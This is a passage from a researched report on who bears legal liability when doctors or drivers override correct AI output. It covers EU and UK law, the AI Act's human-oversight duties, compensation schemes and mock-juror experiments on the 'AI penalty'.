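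For a claim about workload, the patient needs the rota, the number of scans the radiologist read that shift, and evidence that a competent radiologist with more time would have seen the bleed. The hospital may reply that the radiologist could have asked for help or postponed less urgent scans. That reply is weaker if managers had set a target that left two minutes for each scan.

The patient may also object to the order in which the radiologist read the images and saw the software's result. The instructions for some detection products require the radiologist to read the images first. If a hospital using one of these products shows the result first, the maker can cite that in its defence and the patient can use it against the hospital. If the instructions allow either order, the patient has to prove that the other order would have made a difference. The mammography study described earlier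 found that radiologists missed more cancers after a false all-clear, but that is weak evidence on whether they reject more correct flags when they see the flags before reading the images.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's 1985 rules, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive settles this by listing software as a product. BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a talk for German medical technology firms on the draft German law, confirms that this includes cloud-based software and AI systems. A hospital can count as a manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use or substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control. Choosing a threshold from a range the maker provided would probably not be a substantial modification, because the maker foresaw it.

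The directive makes a claim over a correct flag easier in several ways:

- **Disclosure:** Once the patient has presented a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. This could include the scan's score, the maker's tests of other thresholds and complaints from other hospitals. The court can also require the maker to present it in an understandable form.
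- **Presumed defect:** The court presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose that evidence, or if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. A similar presumption covers obvious malfunctions, but it is little use when the software worked.
- **Technical difficulty:** If proving a defect or its causal role is excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient only has to show that it is likely. The maker can rebut this presumption and the others.

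The directive keeps a rule from 1985 that matters at least as much in an override case. If a defective product contributed to the harm, the maker must compensate the patient in full, even if a third party, such as a careless radiologist, also contributed. The maker can then seek a contribution from the hospital if national law allows. The patient still has to prove a defect or establish a presumption of one, and the presumptions do not help with a negligence claim against the hospital. A separate AI liability directive would have extended disclosure duties to deployers of high-risk systems, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

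The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Software that a hospital bought earlier stays under the old rules, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring it under the new ones.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. In the summer of 2026, three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps and five had made no visible progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany then adopted its law and published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027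 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

These delays can affect patients, because a directive alone does not give one private party a claim against another. Until a state passes its law, its courts can only interpret existing rules in line with the directive as far as possible. National laws may also differ, even though the directive generally forbids stricter or looser rules. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain there.

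Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and it is still unsettled whether standalone software is a product under that Act.

### Duties to make human oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Users must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and disregard or override it. Article 13 requires instructions that state how accurate the system is and when it may fail. Deployers must follow those instructions under Article 26 and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that made its radiologists responsible for the final decision without giving them time to make it would have trouble showing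 that it had supported them.

Article 14 also requires makers to help users stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article does not mention the opposite tendency, to dismiss correct output, although a system that gives users too many false alarms is also hard to oversee.

These duties, like the duty to keep logs, will not apply to bleed-detection software until August 2028, under the timetable summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. After that, if a maker breaches Article 14, a court could presume that its product is defective under the product liability rules. Until then, a patient could try the same argument using the EU's medical device rules, which already require makers to reduce the risk of errors caused by a device's design.

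Some software may avoid the AI Act's duties altogether. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* describes a narrower definition of "safety component", under which functions that only assist users or improve performance are not automatically high-risk. The examples are features whose failure would not endanger health, so a maker of bleed-detection software could hardly rely on this exception. The Act leaves most requirements for AI systems in cars to vehicle safety law.

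In 2016, the US Congress excluded some clinical decision software from FDA device regulation. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images, and it must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. Software that detects bleeds on scans is therefore still regulated as a device. A program that recommended a blood thinner from a patient's records could qualify for the exclusion if it showed the reasons for the recommendation. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to some programs that offer a single recommendation.

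A maker that relies on the exclusion can still be sued, but the patient may have less information because no regulator will have reviewed the program's error rates. The exclusion requires the maker to have shown the doctor the program's reasons, so if those reasons were obscure, the patient can argue that the program never qualified. These rules cover the product, not a hospital's staffing levels or reading order.

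### When a driver overrides the car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between the person in the driving seat and the company responsible for how the car drives itself. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, a person who is in a position to take control but is not driving is the "user-in-charge". The company, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for how the car drives and can be fined or lose its authorisation. If the car signals the user-in-charge to take over, they must do so within a set time, after which they can be prosecuted as a driver again. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

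Compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim without proof that anyone was negligent, and can then try to recover the money from the maker. An override changes this:

| Who is in control | Who answers for the driving | How an injured pedestrian is compensated |
|---|---|---|
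| A driver using driver assistance | The driver | By the driver's insurer, if the driver was negligent |
| An authorised self-driving feature | The authorised self-driving entity | By the car's insurer, without proof of negligence |
| A person who has taken over from that feature | That person, as the driver | By the driver's insurer, if the driver was negligent |

Suppose a person takes over a self-driving car because they reasonably believe it is about to hit a child, and they swerve into a pedestrian. The "child" was a shadow, and the car would have passed safely. The pedestrian may get nothing, because the person was not negligent and the car was no longer driving itself. If the car had hit the pedestrian while driving itself, its insurer would have had to pay. German law avoids this difference by making a vehicle's keeper liable for most injuries it causes, whether a person or a system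 was driving.

The pedestrian could still sue the carmaker if the design led to a bad override. For example, the driver may have turned off the self-driving feature by brushing against the wheel, or the display may not have shown who was in control. The carmaker would answer that people must be able to take over when the system is wrong, and that international rules for emergency braking let the driver interrupt it. Recorded data would matter to both sides, because a takeover one second before a crash raises different questions from one ten seconds before.

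Under the EU directive, an injured driver's fault can reduce or cancel the driver's compensation from the carmaker, but it cannot reduce an injured pedestrian's. In the United States, juries often assign each party a percentage of the fault. In 2025, a Florida jury assigned a third of it to Tesla even though the driver had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

### Whether clinicians carry other people's liability

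Those who think clinicians carry too much liability argue that a patient can more easily win a case against a clinician than against a maker. The patient already has the radiologist's report and can ask another radiologist to criticise it. To sue the maker, the patient needs software experts and the maker's internal documents. The maker's contract may also state that the clinician is responsible for every decision. Under the EU directive, such a clause cannot limit the patient's claim against the maker, but it may affect how the maker and hospital later divide the cost. On this argument, the radiologist is in the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

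The argument against making the software maker share liability is that an override is the clinician's own decision. The maker contributes to the error when a doctor follows a wrong answer from its software, but if the doctor rejects a right answer, the error may be the doctor's alone. If the maker had to pay anyway, clinicians and hospitals would have less reason to take correct warnings seriously, and makers might design software that is harder to overrule.

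A doctor's employer or insurer usually pays the compensation, but a claim can damage the doctor's career. American insurers must report malpractice payments made for an individual practitioner to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals check before letting a doctor practise there. If a hospital's understaffing contributes to an error, the hospital may therefore pay the compensation while the payment is recorded against the doctor.

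Litigation so far does not settle the argument. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) examines 12 US legal cases and 19 other reported harms from 2021 to 2024. Eleven of the legal cases concerned AI systems that affected clinical decisions, and Mansi and Riedl highlight insurers that used algorithms to deny care. They conclude that liability rules should reflect everyone who shapes how AI affects patients. But the sample is small and not meant to be complete, and it does not measure how often doctors are held liable for failures by makers or hospitals.

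Clinicians therefore have the strongest case when they overrode the AI because of something the maker or hospital controlled, such as constant false alarms or an unmanageable workload.

### Ways to share the cost

One proposal would make the hospital liable for all negligent care on its premises, including care by independent doctors. The patient would sue only the hospital, which could then recover part of the cost from the maker. This would give hospitals a strong reason to monitor false alarms and arrange second readings. It would not help a patient harmed by a reasonable override unless the hospital had done something wrong.

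Makers can also promise to cover losses. The American Medical Association argues that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses, and Digital Diagnostics, which makes an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance for it. Such promises cover the system's mistakes, so they would not apply if the system correctly detected a bleed and the radiologist rejected the finding.

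The law professor David Vladeck proposed in 2014 that the companies behind a driverless car could be held liable together as a common enterprise, so the victim would not have to prove which of them was at fault. Extending this to hospitals and software makers would help patients when responsibility is hard to divide. It would also make software makers pay for overrides they could not have prevented, unless the law let them recover the money from the hospital.

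**No-fault compensation** goes further by paying patients without first deciding who was to blame. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett argued in 2021 that AI strengthens the case for such schemes in health care. But existing schemes don't cover every bad outcome. Sweden's patient insurance compares the care with what an experienced specialist would have done, and New Zealand's Court of Appeal held in 2017 that a "failure" to treat implies a departure from some standard. A patient with a bleed so faint that most specialists would have missed it might get nothing from either scheme.

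A scheme for AI-assisted care could avoid this by paying every patient harmed because a clinician rejected a correct warning. The cost would depend on how often rejected warnings led to serious injury. The Moscow radiologists missed 12 flagged bleeds in 3,409 scans. If one such miss in 50 led to a payment of $500,000, an invented figure, a levy of about $35 per scan would cover the payments. If it were one in 500, the levy would be about $3.50. The scheme's designers would also have to justify compensating these patients but not those whose bleeds both the radiologist and the software missed.

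The EU directive lets member states set up compensation schemes, but only for people injured by defective products who cannot get compensation from anyone liable. A patient harmed when a clinician reasonably overrides sound software is outside that provision, so a state would have to cover them through a wider scheme for medical injuries. Hospitals would also need a separate way to investigate overrides, because a fund that pays regardless of fault gives nobody a reason to explain what went wrong.

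## Experiments in which people judge doctors

Too few cases involving medical AI have reached court to show how American juries or German medical experts would judge an override. Researchers have therefore invented cases and asked members of the public, and some physicians, to judge them.

### A chemotherapy dose that harmed the patient

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer turned the ovarian cancer scenarios of Price, Gerke and Cohen into an experiment. In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 US adults, matched to the population by age, race and sex. Each participant read about a physician whose hospital routinely used Oncology-AI, a system with all the necessary regulatory approvals. The system recommended either the standard dose of a drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected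 the recommendation, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision in similar circumstances. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

| Dose the AI recommended | Physician's decision | Dose the patient received | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept | Standard | 5.77 |
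| Standard | Reject | Nonstandard | 3.87 |
| Nonstandard | Accept | Nonstandard | 5.09 |
| Nonstandard | Reject | Standard | 4.55 |

The ratings best matched the "follow both" model, one of four patterns the researchers had described. In this model, jurors give a physician credit for providing standard care and separate credit for doing what the AI recommended. The other patterns were high scores for both physicians who accepted the AI's advice, if jurors cared only about whether the physician followed it; high scores for both physicians who gave 900 mg, if jurors cared only about standard care; and similar scores for all four, if neither mattered.

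Physicians scored higher when the AI supported their decision and when they gave standard care, and the two effects were additive. The physician who rejected the standard dose had neither advantage and scored 3.87. The AI's support alone raised the score by 1.22 points, to 5.09, and standard care alone raised it by 0.68 points, to 4.55. The physician with both scored 1.90 points higher than the one with neither, exactly the sum of the two separate gains. The AI's support therefore raised scores nearly twice as much as standard care did.

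The physician who rejected the standard advice also gave five times the usual dose, which jurors would probably have disliked even if the hospital had no AI. The 1.90-point gap between accepting and rejecting that advice therefore doesn't measure only how jurors react to an override.

An average can also hide a divided jury pool, in which some people care only about the AI's advice and others only about standard care. Tobia and colleagues checked for this in the cases where the AI's advice differed from standard care. A divided pool should have produced two clusters of ratings, but the ratings formed only one. When asked directly, 77% of participants rated the importance of both factors at or above the middle of the scale.

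Price and colleagues had concluded that a doctor who rejects an unusual dose recommended by an AI and gives the standard one is probably not liable, even if the patient is harmed, but participants gave that doctor the second-lowest rating. The low rating might never matter in practice, because a judge can end a claim before trial if nobody can reasonably dispute that the doctor gave standard care. The rating of 5.09 for accepting the unusual dose also fits their prediction that following AI advice over standard care would become a defence before rejecting AI advice became a ground for liability.

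Tobia and colleagues call the rejected advice correct, but their scenario establishes only that the dose the patient received harmed her. A woman harmed by 900 mg might have fared no better on 4,500 mg. Many participants may have assumed that the other dose would have worked, which is understandable but not supported by the facts. Strictly, the experiment measures how people judge a doctor's rejection of AI advice when harm follows, whether or not the AI was right.

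The researchers also excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished, for failing comprehension questions. That left 401 people in the group that read about accepting standard advice but only 284 in the group that read about rejecting nonstandard advice. If the groups started at about the same size, people in the second group failed more often, and those who remained may have been unusually attentive. The main results still held when the researchers put the excluded people back in.

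### The same case three years later

Tacconelli and colleagues, whose team includes all three researchers from the first study, repeated the experiment in 2023 with American and German adults, and in 2023–24 with physicians at four German university hospitals. After exclusions, they analysed the answers of 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians. They asked the adults to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit and the physicians to imagine being medical experts. All participants read that the treatment had caused the patient's decline, so they only had to decide whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have chosen it.

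| AI's advice and physician's decision | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints one of the physicians' scores as 60.07, which must mean 6.07 on a seven-point scale.)

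All three groups gave their lowest rating to the physician who rejected standard advice. Among American adults, the two kinds of credit again added up exactly, with 0.42 points for the AI's support, 0.29 for standard care, and 0.71 for both. Tacconelli and colleagues take this as evidence that the "follow both" model still holds despite rapid changes in public attitudes to AI.

The pattern held, but the effect was smaller. Among American adults, the gap in ratings between physicians who accepted standard advice and those who rejected it fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Most of the change came from a 0.87-point rise in the rating for rejecting the advice, while the rating for accepting it fell by 0.32. In 2023, the average participant rated even the physician who rejected the advice closer to "reasonable" than to "unreasonable".

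Americans may have become less impressed by AI between 2020 and 2023, or more willing to let doctors disagree with it. But the later study also used a different recruitment company, worded the question differently, and excluded nearly half of its American participants, any of which could have changed the ratings. A doctor who wants to know how much an override might count against them in court should therefore not rely on the 2020 figure, and the ratings could change again.

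The German physicians were more lenient than American adults by about two thirds of a point on average. This could matter in German courts, which rely on medical experts. Tacconelli and colleagues caution, however, that physicians recruited from university hospitals may lack the specialist and courtroom experience of court-appointed experts.

They also conclude that "follow both" describes these physicians best, but the evidence is weaker than for American adults. The physicians rated accepting the AI's advice almost identically whether the patient received the standard dose or five times as much. Overall, giving standard care made no statistically significant difference to their ratings (p = 0.23), whereas following the AI did. A model in which physicians care only about whether their colleague followed the AI would fit nearly as well, and 248 physicians are too few to decide between the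 two models.

Tacconelli and colleagues report that when the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, all three groups gave equivalent ratings to accepting and rejecting it. Their test counted two ratings as equivalent if it could rule out a difference of half a standard deviation or more, which is about 0.8 points among the American and German adults. That margin is generous, because the German adults' 0.51-point gap for standard advice would also have passed, yet the article treats that gap as meaningful. In the 2020 data, participants rated accepting nonstandard advice 0.54 points higher than rejecting it, a difference that was statistically significant but also counted as equivalent. The evidence supports the claim that rejecting nonstandard advice lowers jurors' opinion of a doctor only a little, but not the claim that it has no effect.

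### Penalty or credit

Neither chemotherapy experiment included a physician who worked without AI, so it is impossible to tell whether participants marked physicians down for rejecting the AI's advice or marked them up for accepting it. If a physician without AI had given the 4,500 mg dose and participants had rated that decision 3.87, then rejecting the advice would have had no effect on the rating, and accepting it would have raised the rating by 1.22 points. If they had rated it 5.09, accepting would have had no effect, and rejecting would have lowered the rating by 1.22 points. Measuring the AI penalty, the extra blame a physician receives because an AI gave the right answer, requires a comparison with the same error made without AI.

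Earlier experiments of this kind used simpler decision aids than today's AI systems. In one, described in *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo, 2006), 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about a doctor whose patient came to harm. Depending on the version, the doctor had agreed with a computer aid, followed it against their own opinion, rejected its advice, or used no aid. Participants blamed the doctor less for agreeing with the aid or following it, but blamed the doctor who rejected its advice about as much as the one who used no aid. The medical students judged the doctor less harshly than the undergraduates did, but accurately predicted the undergraduates' answers.

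For *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008), jury-eligible adults across the United States watched a filmed malpractice trial on DVD. The case concerned a surgeon who had to decide whether to operate for suspected appendicitis. In some versions, the surgeon used a diagnostic aid that adds up points for the patient's symptoms and test results. Using the aid did not affect whether mock jurors found that the surgeon had met the standard of care. However, jurors who found a breach wanted harsher punishment for a surgeon who had defied the aid than for one who had followed it.

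*Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), an earlier conference abstract on the experiment, also reports the harsher punishment but differs on the verdicts. It reports that, among 655 mock jurors, a finding of breach was more likely when the score pointed to appendicitis and the surgeon ignored it. It reports no similar effect on verdicts when the score advised against operating. The later article should carry more weight, but the discrepancy makes it hard to treat the experiment as firm evidence that overriding an aid leaves verdicts unaffected.

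### A brain bleed that the AI had found

The first clear measurement of an AI penalty in medicine comes from an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They gave 652 people the stroke case, in which a radiologist misses a brain bleed, and 682 others a case in which a radiologist misses a lung cancer and the patient dies after treatment is delayed. Within each case, the researchers assigned participants at random to one of five versions. All participants then answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share in each group that answered no and so sided with the patient:

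| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

This design avoids the problem with the chemotherapy case, because the story makes clear that the bleed was on the scan and that the AI had found it. The radiologist also made the same error in every version, so any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from what participants read about the AI.

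For the brain bleed, the AI penalty is 16.6 percentage points, the difference between 72.9% and 56.3%. With about 130 people in each group, a rough calculation gives a likely range of 5 to 28 points. For the cancer case, the penalty is 13.5 points, with a likely range of about 3 to 24. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a penalty exists but only a loose estimate of its size.

When the AI also missed the bleed, 50.0% sided with the patient, 22.9 points below the 72.9% when the AI found it. That difference is not a good measure of the penalty for missing a bleed the AI found, because it also includes any protection the radiologist gained from the AI making the same error. The protection was small in this experiment. The AI's own miss lowered the share siding with the patient by 6.3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.33), and by only 1.7 points in the cancer case.

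Pezzo's participants had reacted the other way, giving doctors credit for agreeing with the aid and no clear penalty for defying it. The doctors in that experiment used a different kind of aid, and participants rated fault instead of answering yes or no about the duty of care. People may also judge a missed abnormality differently from other wrong diagnoses, because a correct finding from the AI suggests that the abnormality was plainly visible.

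Jurors are partly justified in blaming a radiologist more for missing an abnormality that an AI system flagged, because the flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again. This extra blame, the "AI penalty", is a bias only if jurors think the flag was more reliable than it was, or assume that what software can detect must be obvious to a person.

Even without AI, more than half of the participants found against the radiologist for missing a bleed that left a patient brain-damaged. The AI penalty increased that share.

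### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

The last row of the table covers participants who learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false. In the brain bleed case, the share siding with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. That was below the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment found no remaining penalty for overriding the AI.

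In the cancer case, the share fell only from 78.7% to 73.1% when jurors were given the same information, a difference that could be due to chance. The result lies between those for a correct AI with no stated error rate and for no AI. With groups this small, jurors may have ignored the information, or it may have removed much of the penalty. The researchers suggest that participants may have viewed the two diseases, or the severity of the harm, differently. One patient had brain damage and the other died. The cases also differed in the organ, the type of scan and how quickly the harm followed, so it is impossible to tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

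In the AJMC interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein suggests that public enthusiasm leads people to overestimate AI's accuracy, so they find it hard to excuse a radiologist who contradicted it. On this account, hearing an error rate corrects that belief. Jurors who heard nothing about errors would have treated the AI's flag as close to certain, while those who heard the 50% figure would have seen that the radiologist could have had a good reason to reject it.

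But jurors might not have used the figure. In a passage that AuntMinnie quotes, the researchers suggest that "priming people with the notion of [stochastic] imperfection" in AI could make them more forgiving of a radiologist's mistakes too. If so, any reminder that AI makes errors would help the defence, whatever the error rate. A future experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some jurors that 10% of the flags are false and others that 90% are. Jurors who understand the figure should be much harder on the radiologist when it is 10%, while priming alone would produce little difference between the groups.

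The researchers also told some participants the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its negative results that are wrong. When the AI had missed the bleed too, telling participants that this rate was 1% reduced the share who sided with the patient from 50.0% to 34.0%. Participants may have concluded that the bleed was unusually hard to see, because even an AI whose negative results were rarely wrong had missed it.

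If they reasoned that way, they may have given the 1% too much weight. Suppose 50 scans in 1,000 show a bleed and the AI misses 10 of them. It has missed a fifth of the bleeds, but only about 1% of its negative results are wrong, because it also correctly cleared more than 900 scans. A bleed that such an AI misses is not necessarily exceptionally faint. A patient's lawyer could explain this by telling jurors the AI's sensitivity, which is 80% in this example.

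In court, each side would therefore have reason to choose the error rate that helps it most. The defence would present the 50% figure, and the patient's lawyer could reply that the same product found nearly every bleed. Participants in the experiment heard only one figure, and nobody disputed it or explained what it meant for this scan. The 24.1-point drop is probably close to the largest that such a disclosure could produce.

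### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026, the same research team published a study that tested a change in how radiologists work. It used the stroke case again, with 282 people recruited online. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it once before seeing the AI's result and again after the flag. The radiologist never found a bleed, and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions.

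Before reading the case, participants received an instruction on the standard of care, like one a judge might give. According to AJMC, when the radiologist in the case read the images once, 106 of 142 participants (nearly 75%) found against the radiologist. When the radiologist read them twice, 74 of 140 (53%) did. Penn State describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but the increase calculated from these counts is about 41%.

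The 2026 experiment directly shows that mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who had read the scan twice. The result for one reading is close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment, so different participants reacted to the same situation in much the same way. The result for two readings is close to the earlier 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI, which might mean that a second reading removes the AI penalty. But the 2026 experiment had no version without AI, so that conclusion depends on comparing groups from two experiments run at different times.

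Participants had reasonable grounds for leniency toward a radiologist who read the scan twice. The question was about care, and a second reading takes effort. The second miss also suggests that the bleed was hard to see. But participants could have reacted the opposite way, because the radiologist had two chances to find the bleed and missed it both times.

In the version with two readings, the radiologist also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result, which may have made the later disagreement look more like an independent judgment. Researchers could test which difference mattered by adding a version in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after the AI flags it. If participants were equally lenient toward that radiologist, a hospital could get the same legal benefit by asking for a second look only at flagged scans, which would take much less time. Reading every scan before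 seeing the AI's result would be worth the extra work only if it helped patients or if jurors cared about the order.

In the interview, Bernstein says each practice has to decide for itself how to trade reading time against liability. The experiment measured only liability. It did not test whether radiologists who read twice find more bleeds, or whether jurors give the same credit when the AI also missed the bleed. A radiologist would also have to prove in court that the first reading took place, and a report saved before the flag would be better evidence than memory.

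### The chance of harm

Every version of these four experiments ends with an injured patient. Most doctors who disagree with an AI never face a jury, and in the Moscow records, about 96% of the flags that the radiologists' reports contradicted were false. The headline of Bettelheim's (2026) Axios article on the research, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, could therefore give the false impression that disagreeing with AI is generally dangerous for doctors.

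A doctor's risk of being held liable depends on both the chance that the patient is harmed and how jurors would react to the harm. The experiments measure only jurors' reactions, as Tobia and colleagues point out about their own. To use invented figures, suppose a doctor believes the AI's advice is wrong and that following it would harm 20 patients in 100, compared with 5 in 100 if the doctor rejects it. Suppose also that jurors would find the doctor liable for 40% of the injuries if the doctor had accepted the advice and 60% if the doctor had rejected it. Accepting the advice would then lead to 8 findings of liability per 100 patients, and rejecting it would lead to 3. A doctor with good grounds for disagreeing could therefore reduce both the harm to patients and the legal risk by overriding the AI, even though jurors would judge each bad override more harshly.

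The calculation assumes the doctor's estimate of the harm is sound. An overconfident doctor would get the opposite result, with more injured patients and a harsher jury for each one.

### From individual answers to a verdict

Participants in the four experiments answered alone, whereas real jurors discuss the case and have to reach a joint verdict. Discussion could enlarge the AI penalty. If courts drew juries of twelve at random from people like those in the 2025 experiment, a majority of jurors would initially favour the patient in about 56% of juries if the radiologist had no AI, and in about 92% if the AI had found the bleed. If juries usually reached the verdict that most of their members favoured at the start, the penalty would grow from 17 points among individuals to about 36 points among juries.

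Discussion could also reduce the penalty. One juror might point out that software raises false alarms, which could have some of the effect that the 50% figure had in the experiment. In *Diverging Decisions?*, a study of civil mock juries, participants recorded the verdict they favoured, then had 30 minutes to agree on one as a group. Researchers could use the same procedure with the stroke case to test whether groups judge the radiologist more or less harshly than their members do alone.

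The short written cases also left out opposing experts. At a trial, the patient's expert might say that competent radiologists always return to the images after a flag, while the radiologist's expert might say that competent radiologists reject such flags every day. Tobia and colleagues suggest that jurors might tend to believe whichever expert favours the AI, though nobody had tested this. Participants in the written cases also had little to go on except the AI's result and the harm, so they may have relied on the AI more than a jury would after days of expert testimony. In the published analysis of the filmed appendicitis trial, the decision aid did not affect verdicts, which offers some support for this, but the aid was only a simple score.

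Jurors would also see the scan. Brady quotes a warning by the radiologist Leonard Berlin that once someone points out an abnormality, it becomes obvious even to lay jurors, who then find it hard to forgive a trained radiologist for missing it. If showing the images led most jurors to find against the radiologist even without AI, the AI's flag could add less to that number. But software that outlines the bleed would also give the patient's lawyer a picture of the exact mark the radiologist saw and rejected.

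Jurors' likely reactions also matter in the many claims that settle, because lawyers consider them when deciding how much to offer or accept. An insurer that believed jurors judge doctors much more harshly for rejecting an AI's flag might pay more to settle such a case, even if a real jury would have been more forgiving.

The main question in all four experiments also concerned only the doctor. Participants who thought the patient deserved compensation could not award it against the hospital for allowing too little time or the maker for a poorly designed alert. Some may have found against the radiologist because that was the only way to compensate the patient. An experiment with all three as defendants would show how much blame jurors would shift from the radiologist to the hospital or the maker.

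## Experiments in which people judge drivers and judges

In the brain bleed experiment, mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed if an AI had found it. Experiments so far suggest that drivers face no such penalty for overruling a machine that was right, and that judges face a small one at most. If people generally object to such overrides, drivers and judges should face a penalty similar to the radiologist's, but the experiments differ so much in design that it is hard to compare the professions.

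### A driver who overrides a correct car

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked US residents to judge fatal crashes in cars where a main driver steers and a backup driver watches and can override. In one story, a self-driving car is travelling in the right-hand lane of a mountain road, with its passenger, Hank, as the backup driver. A man is walking in the left-hand lane. The car stays in its lane, where it will hit nobody, but Hank overrides it, changes lanes and kills the man. The researchers call this a "bad intervention" because the backup driver replaces a safe decision with a fatal one.

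Other participants read the same story with a person or a machine in either role, or with only one driver. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The answers to the two questions did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them. The first study had 786 participants and the second had 779.

| Who made the fatal swerve | Whose correct decision they overrode | Rating, study 1 | Rating, study 2 |
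|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A machine's | 86.9 | 83.1 |
| A person | Another person's | 84.2 | not tested |
| A person | Nobody's (lone driver) | not tested | 84.5 |
| A machine | A person's | 83.9 | 78.2 |
| A machine | Another machine's | 81.1 | not tested |
| A machine | Nobody's (lone driver) | not tested | 80.6 |

Main drivers who had kept to a safe course scored only 16 to 24. In the researchers' statistical model, making the error added about 63 points for machines in the first study and 56 in the second, and 2 or 3 points more for people. The team's journal article, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), gives the averages across people and machines, 64 and 58. The small difference between people and machines could be due to chance, so participants blamed whoever made the error, whether person or machine.

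The researchers were not looking for an AI penalty, but their ratings can be used to check for one. A person who overrode a correct car scored 83.1, compared with 84.5 for a lone driver who made the same swerve. By a rough calculation, the penalty is between −6 and +3 points out of 100. People who overrode a correct machine also scored about the same as people who overrode a correct person.

Hank's error may have been too obvious for the car's correct decision to matter. Participants knew that a man was in the other lane and that the lane ahead was clear, and the story gave Hank no reason to swerve, so they could see what he should have done without knowing the car's decision. Ratings of about 85 also left little room for an increase. In addition, the car was driving rather than advising, so Hank interfered with something that was already going well, whereas a radiologist has to write a report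 with or without AI.

In a third study, people would die whichever lane the car took. The car was on course to kill one person, and Hank overrode it and killed five. Participants rated him only 38, and they rated a lone driver who made the same choice 36. The rating therefore depended heavily on how clear the right choice was and hardly at all on whether a machine had made that choice first.

Participants put little blame on the car or the carmaker after an override. In the second study, participants rated the blame on one or the other at 22 when a person overrode a correct self-driving car, compared with 18 when the driver of an ordinary car made the same swerve.

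### When the car and the person both make a mistake

The same participants also read about a "missed intervention". The man is now in the car's lane, the brakes fail, and the main driver does not swerve into the empty lane beside it. The backup driver could override this decision but does nothing, so both make a mistake. When a person and a machine shared the car, participants rated the person about 20 points higher than the machine in the first study and 17 points higher in the second.

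The gap arose because participants judged a machine less harshly when a person was there to share the blame. A machine that failed to swerve as main driver scored 57 if its backup was a person and 68 if its backup was another machine, although it did the same thing in both cases. A machine with no backup scored 75.6, and a lone human driver scored 75.7.

The researchers worry that juries will let carmakers off too lightly after such crashes. In the published article, they repeated the test with stories that looked like newspaper reports. The gap between person and machine was 11 points among 375 participants, but less than 3 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000. The direction was the same each time, but the gap may be too small in the general population to change many verdicts.

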